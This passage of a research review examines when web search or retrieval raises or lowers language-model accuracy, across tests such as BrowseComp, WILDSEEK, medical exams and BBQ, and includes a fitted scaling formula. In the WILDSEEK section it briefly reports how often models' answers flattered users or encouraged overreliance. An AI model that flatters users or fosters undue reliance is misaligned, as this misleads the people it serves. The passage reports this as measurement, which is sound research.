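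The searching agents still scored 25 to 40 points lower on the newer test than on BrowseComp, although people needed about the same effort for both. On BrowseComp-Plus, which derives from BrowseComp, more than half of the agents' queries contained names or ideas that first appeared in their own reasoning, not in the search results. An agent that half remembers an answer can search for it by name and confirm it, but it has to find a new fact from the clues alone. Knowledge from training therefore makes searching easier, even though it also reduces the need to search.

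The same study removed every supporting document from the BrowseComp-Plus collection and let six models search what was left. A question counted as correct if any of a model's four attempts was right. On average, the models scored 26.1% without search and 6.2% with it. The open model MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

The models thus failed on at least three quarters of the questions they could answer unaided. Some of these failures may be abstentions, which are reasonable when a search finds no support. Real searches also rarely fail on every question. But any system that searches a limited collection will sometimes get questions its documents don't cover, and these results suggest that models are bad at using what they already know when a search fails.

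### Everyday questions

Most people's questions are neither new nor obscure. Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *WILDSEEK*, collected 3,077 questions that people had put to chatbots between 2023 and 2025. One person asked whether someone allergic to azithromycin can take amoxicillin. The researchers asked three models the factual questions with and without web search. Software split each answer into claims and checked them against Google results. These are the scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

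| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.890 | 0.896 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.867 | 0.916 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.878 | 0.852 |

Only Gemini's improvement was statistically significant. The statistical test looked only for improvements, so Claude's drop may or may not be more than noise.

One reason for the small effect is that the models already scored close to 0.9. Another is that the measure doesn't check whether an answer contains the fact the user wanted, so a short, correct answer from memory can score as high as a long, well-researched one. Searching may also lead a model to make more specific claims, each of which could be wrong. Without a human check of the same answers, the study supports only the conclusion that search makes little difference to the share of claims that are true when questions are ordinary, factual and don't depend on recent events.

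The study does not establish whether search makes the facts more accurate in answers to analytical questions, which ask for advice or judgment. Ceron and colleagues estimate that these make up 60% of the questions people ask chatbots when seeking information. The study did measure how often answers to both kinds of question flattered the user or encouraged too much reliance on the model. Search slightly reduced the share of answers that encouraged overreliance, from 16.0% to 13.9%. The text says search also reduced flattery, but the table shows an increase from 9.0% to 19.1%, so the flattery result is unusable.

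### Specialist and reasoning questions

Medical exam questions often describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis or the next step in treatment. A retrieved passage that matches the symptoms may be about a different disease. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models with four retrieval methods and four collections: research abstracts, textbooks, a forum where doctors answered patients, and Yahoo Answers. Each model received the five best-matching documents for every question. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of multiple-choice questions.

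| Model | Closed-book (%) | With the worst collection (%) | With the best collection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7B | 75.7 | 68.6 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 83.3 | 79.7 | 81.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 82.8 | 77.3 | 80.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 86.4 | 82.3 | 86.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 85.6 | 84.0 | 84.9 |

Retrieval lowered the average in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and collection. Nourbakhsh and colleagues describe its effect as small gains, typically within 1 to 2 points of the baseline. That description fits their results on open-ended questions better than this table, where Mistral lost as much as 7 points. They scored each open-ended answer by how much of the reference answer's wording it shared. The largest gains came when models could search the research abstracts from which experts had written the questions. With those abstracts, the 8-billion-parameter Llama's overlap score rose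 from 21.7 to 27.4.

The researchers think the main obstacle is how the models use the retrieved text, though they acknowledge they didn't measure this directly. To test reading separately from searching, they selected 100 yes/no/maybe questions for which a judge model rated all the retrieved documents relevant. On these questions, BM25 retrieval raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama's score from 41% to 66% but lowered the 72-billion-parameter Qwen's from 38% to 35%. When the researchers mixed in 20 unrelated documents, both models fell to about 25%. Guessing among three options would score about 33%, so the long prompts may have stopped some models from giving a usable answer. The small sample makes each score uncertain by about 10 points.

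The results from agentic search are much more favorable. On MedMCQA, all five of these models lost accuracy with every collection, while Tongyi DeepResearch gained 15 points on the longer half of the questions. Its 12-point gain on MedXpertQA, a harder test, is more convincing because the agent found leaked answers to fewer than 1% of those questions. The agent could search again if a page was about the wrong disease, while the models in the other study had to work with the five documents retrieved for them. But the agent also had the whole web and far more room to reason, so we can't tell from these studies which advantage explains its better results.

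*RAG in the Wild* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval from a large store that mixes many kinds of sources. No single source was consistently best, reranking added very little, and models struggled to choose the right source for a question.

Some hard questions need no outside facts. Han and colleagues found that search barely changed scores on the science questions in GPQA, although it helped greatly on HLE. In the dangerous-goods study, search helped with lookups but not, on average, with multiple-choice questions.

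### Questions that already contain what is needed

Searching should help least when the question contains everything needed to answer it. Many questions in BBQ, a test of social bias, are like this. For example, the model is told that a young woman and an old man are waiting for a tram, and is asked which of them is bad with computers. The right answer is that this can't be determined from the story. A web page about older people and technology can only push the model toward the stereotype.

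Encarnación and colleagues tested GPT-5.3 Instant on BBQ and SafetyBench, which covers topics such as mental health and illegal activities. They ran the model through both the ChatGPT website and the developer API.

| Access | BBQ, no search (%) | BBQ, search (%) | SafetyBench, no search (%) | SafetyBench, search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API | 81.9 | 77.8 | 88.5 | 80.6 |
| ChatGPT website | 79.1 | 75.9 | 85.9 | 84.4 |

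Search lowered accuracy in all four comparisons, by between 1.5 and 8 points. The researchers ran every question three times and found that the overall drop was much larger than chance would produce. The drop may not come entirely from misleading pages, because turning search on also changed how the model responded. Through the API, 39% of SafetyBench responses without search gave only the chosen option, compared with 5% with search. The study covers one model, and many of its SafetyBench questions are about facts or good advice that a search could in principle supply.

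### A formula for the gain from retrieval

Singh and colleagues trained their own models to separate the effect of size from that of training. Comparing existing models can't do this, because developers change both at once. They used six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, and trained each on different amounts of web text, up to 100 billion tokens. For each question, the models retrieved five passages from collections of different sizes, called datastores, drawn from the same web crawl.

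Their main measure was how probable a model found the correct answer. They expressed it as a loss *L*, which falls as that probability rises, and fitted this formula:

*L* = *A* *N*^−*α* + *B* *D*^−*β* + *L*₀ − *C* *N*^−*δ* (*D*/10*N*)^−*ζ* log(1 + *ηR*)

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens and *R* the number of tokens in the datastore, all in billions. The terms before the minus sign give the model's loss without retrieval, which falls as the model grows or trains for longer, but never below *L*₀. The term after the minus sign is the gain from retrieval. It grows with the logarithm of the datastore's size, so each doubling of a large datastore adds about the same small amount. The exponents *δ* and *ζ* determine how the gain changes with model size and with training tokens per parameter.

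On Natural Questions, *δ* is 0.60 and *ζ* is 0.26. With the same datastore and equal training per parameter, a model with a tenth of the parameters gains about 4 times as much (10^0.60). Ten times more training per parameter cuts the gain by about 45%. Smaller and less trained models gained more on seven of the nine tests. When the researchers fitted the formula to some of the models' results and used it to predict the rest, the average error was 6.3%. The error rose to 11% when they left out an entire model size, mostly because the formula predicted the smallest model poorly.

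A datastore with one token per model parameter, such as a billion tokens for a billion-parameter model, typically provided 91% of the largest gain from retrieval. Increasing it to as much as 20 tokens per parameter added little.

A small collection may still be too small for looking up particular facts, since a random billion tokens of web text will seldom mention an obscure museum's founding year. On Natural Questions and SimpleQA, the models' exact answers were wrong about equally often whichever datastore they used, even though the right answers became more probable. Much of the gain in probability may come from passages on the right subject that don't state the answer.

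The finding that models keep 72–92% of the gain when they retrieve from their own training text also refers to probability, and it covers the models with 728 million to 3 billion parameters. The extra value of unseen documents approached zero as training per parameter increased. But the seen and unseen documents came from the same crawl, so the unseen ones contained few new kinds of information. Models still need unseen text for events after their training, such as last week's election result.

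Singh and colleagues also calculated how much extra training would match the gain from retrieval. Once a model had received about five training tokens per parameter, each token in the datastore replaced more than one further token of training. That makes retrieval an efficient use of text, though the gain can be small in a well-trained model. Applying the formula to commercial models would require a large extrapolation, because the 3-billion-parameter model received at most 25 training tokens per parameter, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 received more than 1,250.

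### Why probability and accuracy disagree

The pattern reverses when gains are measured by accuracy. Larger and more thoroughly trained models gained more on all six multiple-choice tests that Singh and colleagues could analyze this way. An invented question with two options shows how both results can be true. The numbers are the probabilities that each model gives to the options, out of everything it might write.

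| Model | Right option, before | Wrong option, before | Right option, after | Wrong option, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Large | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Retrieval triples the probability that the small model gives to the right option, but the wrong option also becomes more probable and remains its answer. The large model's probability for the right option rises by less than a third, which is enough to change its answer from wrong to right.

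The researchers found where the reversal occurs by adding a measure between the two: the share of probability given to the right answer among only the listed options. On most of the tests, this measure already favored the larger models. Small models apparently use a passage to recognize the subject and the kind of answer, while larger ones use it to tell the right answer from a similar wrong one. Accuracy is the more relevant measure for a user who needs the right answer.

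### Does retrieval mainly help weak models?

Several results suggest that retrieval helps weaker models more than stronger ones. *RAG in the Wild* found that retrieval mainly benefited smaller models. In the test of everyday questions, only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the cheapest kind of model tested, clearly improved. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) used 250 questions about inertial confinement fusion, in which lasers typically compress the fuel. Evidence from two research agents greatly helped Google's open Gemma 4 but barely helped GPT-5.4.

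Strong models have fewer wrong answers to correct, so the raw gain understates what retrieval does for them. A fairer measure divides the gain by the points a model was missing:

net share recovered = (score with search − closed-book score) / (100 − closed-book score)

| Model | Questions | Closed-book | With search | Net share recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | Fusion | 34.7 | 48.5–49.4 | 21–23 |
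| GPT-5.4 | Fusion | 63.2 | 63.9–64.5 | 2–4 |
| Grok 4 | HLE | 25.4 | 38.6 | 18 |
| Seed 2.0 | HLE | 50.2 | 58.2 | 16 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | BrowseComp | 44.5 | 73.0 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | BrowseComp | 20.4 | 69.8 | 62 |

The Grok scores are the ones Wang and colleagues quote. The last three rows come from *LiveBrowseComp*, which gave each model four attempts per question, so their scores aren't comparable with the others. Within each pair, the model with the lower closed-book score recovered more. But most differences between models are smaller than the differences between kinds of question. GPT-5.4 recovered almost nothing on fusion but 42% of the missing points on the fast-changing facts in Hu and colleagues' test, where an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model recovered 5%.

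The fusion questions probably required GPT-5.4 to reason about physics it already knew. It didn't know the fast-changing facts, but was good at finding and reading them. The small Qwen model didn't know them either, and made poor use of the search results. In the biomedical study, retrieval lowered the accuracy of the three smallest models with every collection. Retrieval therefore helps most when a model doesn't know the answer but can recognize it in a text. Smaller models lack the fact more often than larger ones, but are also less often able to use the page.

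As closed-book scores improve, the gain from retrieval on any fixed test should shrink. The models in the table are older than the best models of late 2026, which probably gain less from retrieval on HLE and BrowseComp.

### Conditions, effects and evidence

| Condition | Effect of retrieval or search on accuracy | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is newer than the training text | Large gain if the system can find a page that states it | Strong: closed-book scores near zero, with gains across many models |
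| The fact is rare and a search can find it | Gain | Strong for the direction. The size of the 2026 trivia gain is doubtful |
| The question asks for one entry in a standard list | Usually a gain | Moderate: one test of three small commercial models |
| The question is an ordinary factual one about nothing recent | Little change | Moderate: three recent models, but software checked the claims |
| The question comes from a medical exam and the model gets a fixed set of passages | Usually a loss, sometimes of several points | Moderate: five open models, none recent |
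| The question is a hard medical one and an agent can search repeatedly | Gain | Moderate: mainly one agent, with leaks on some tests |
| The question tests social bias or safety | Loss of 1.5 to 8 points | Moderate: one model, with repeated runs |
| The search finds only irrelevant or misleading text | Large loss | Moderate: six models, in an artificial setting |
| The model is larger, with the questions unchanged | Smaller gain if it already knows the answers, larger if it reads much better | Mixed: the controlled experiments stop at 3 billion parameters |
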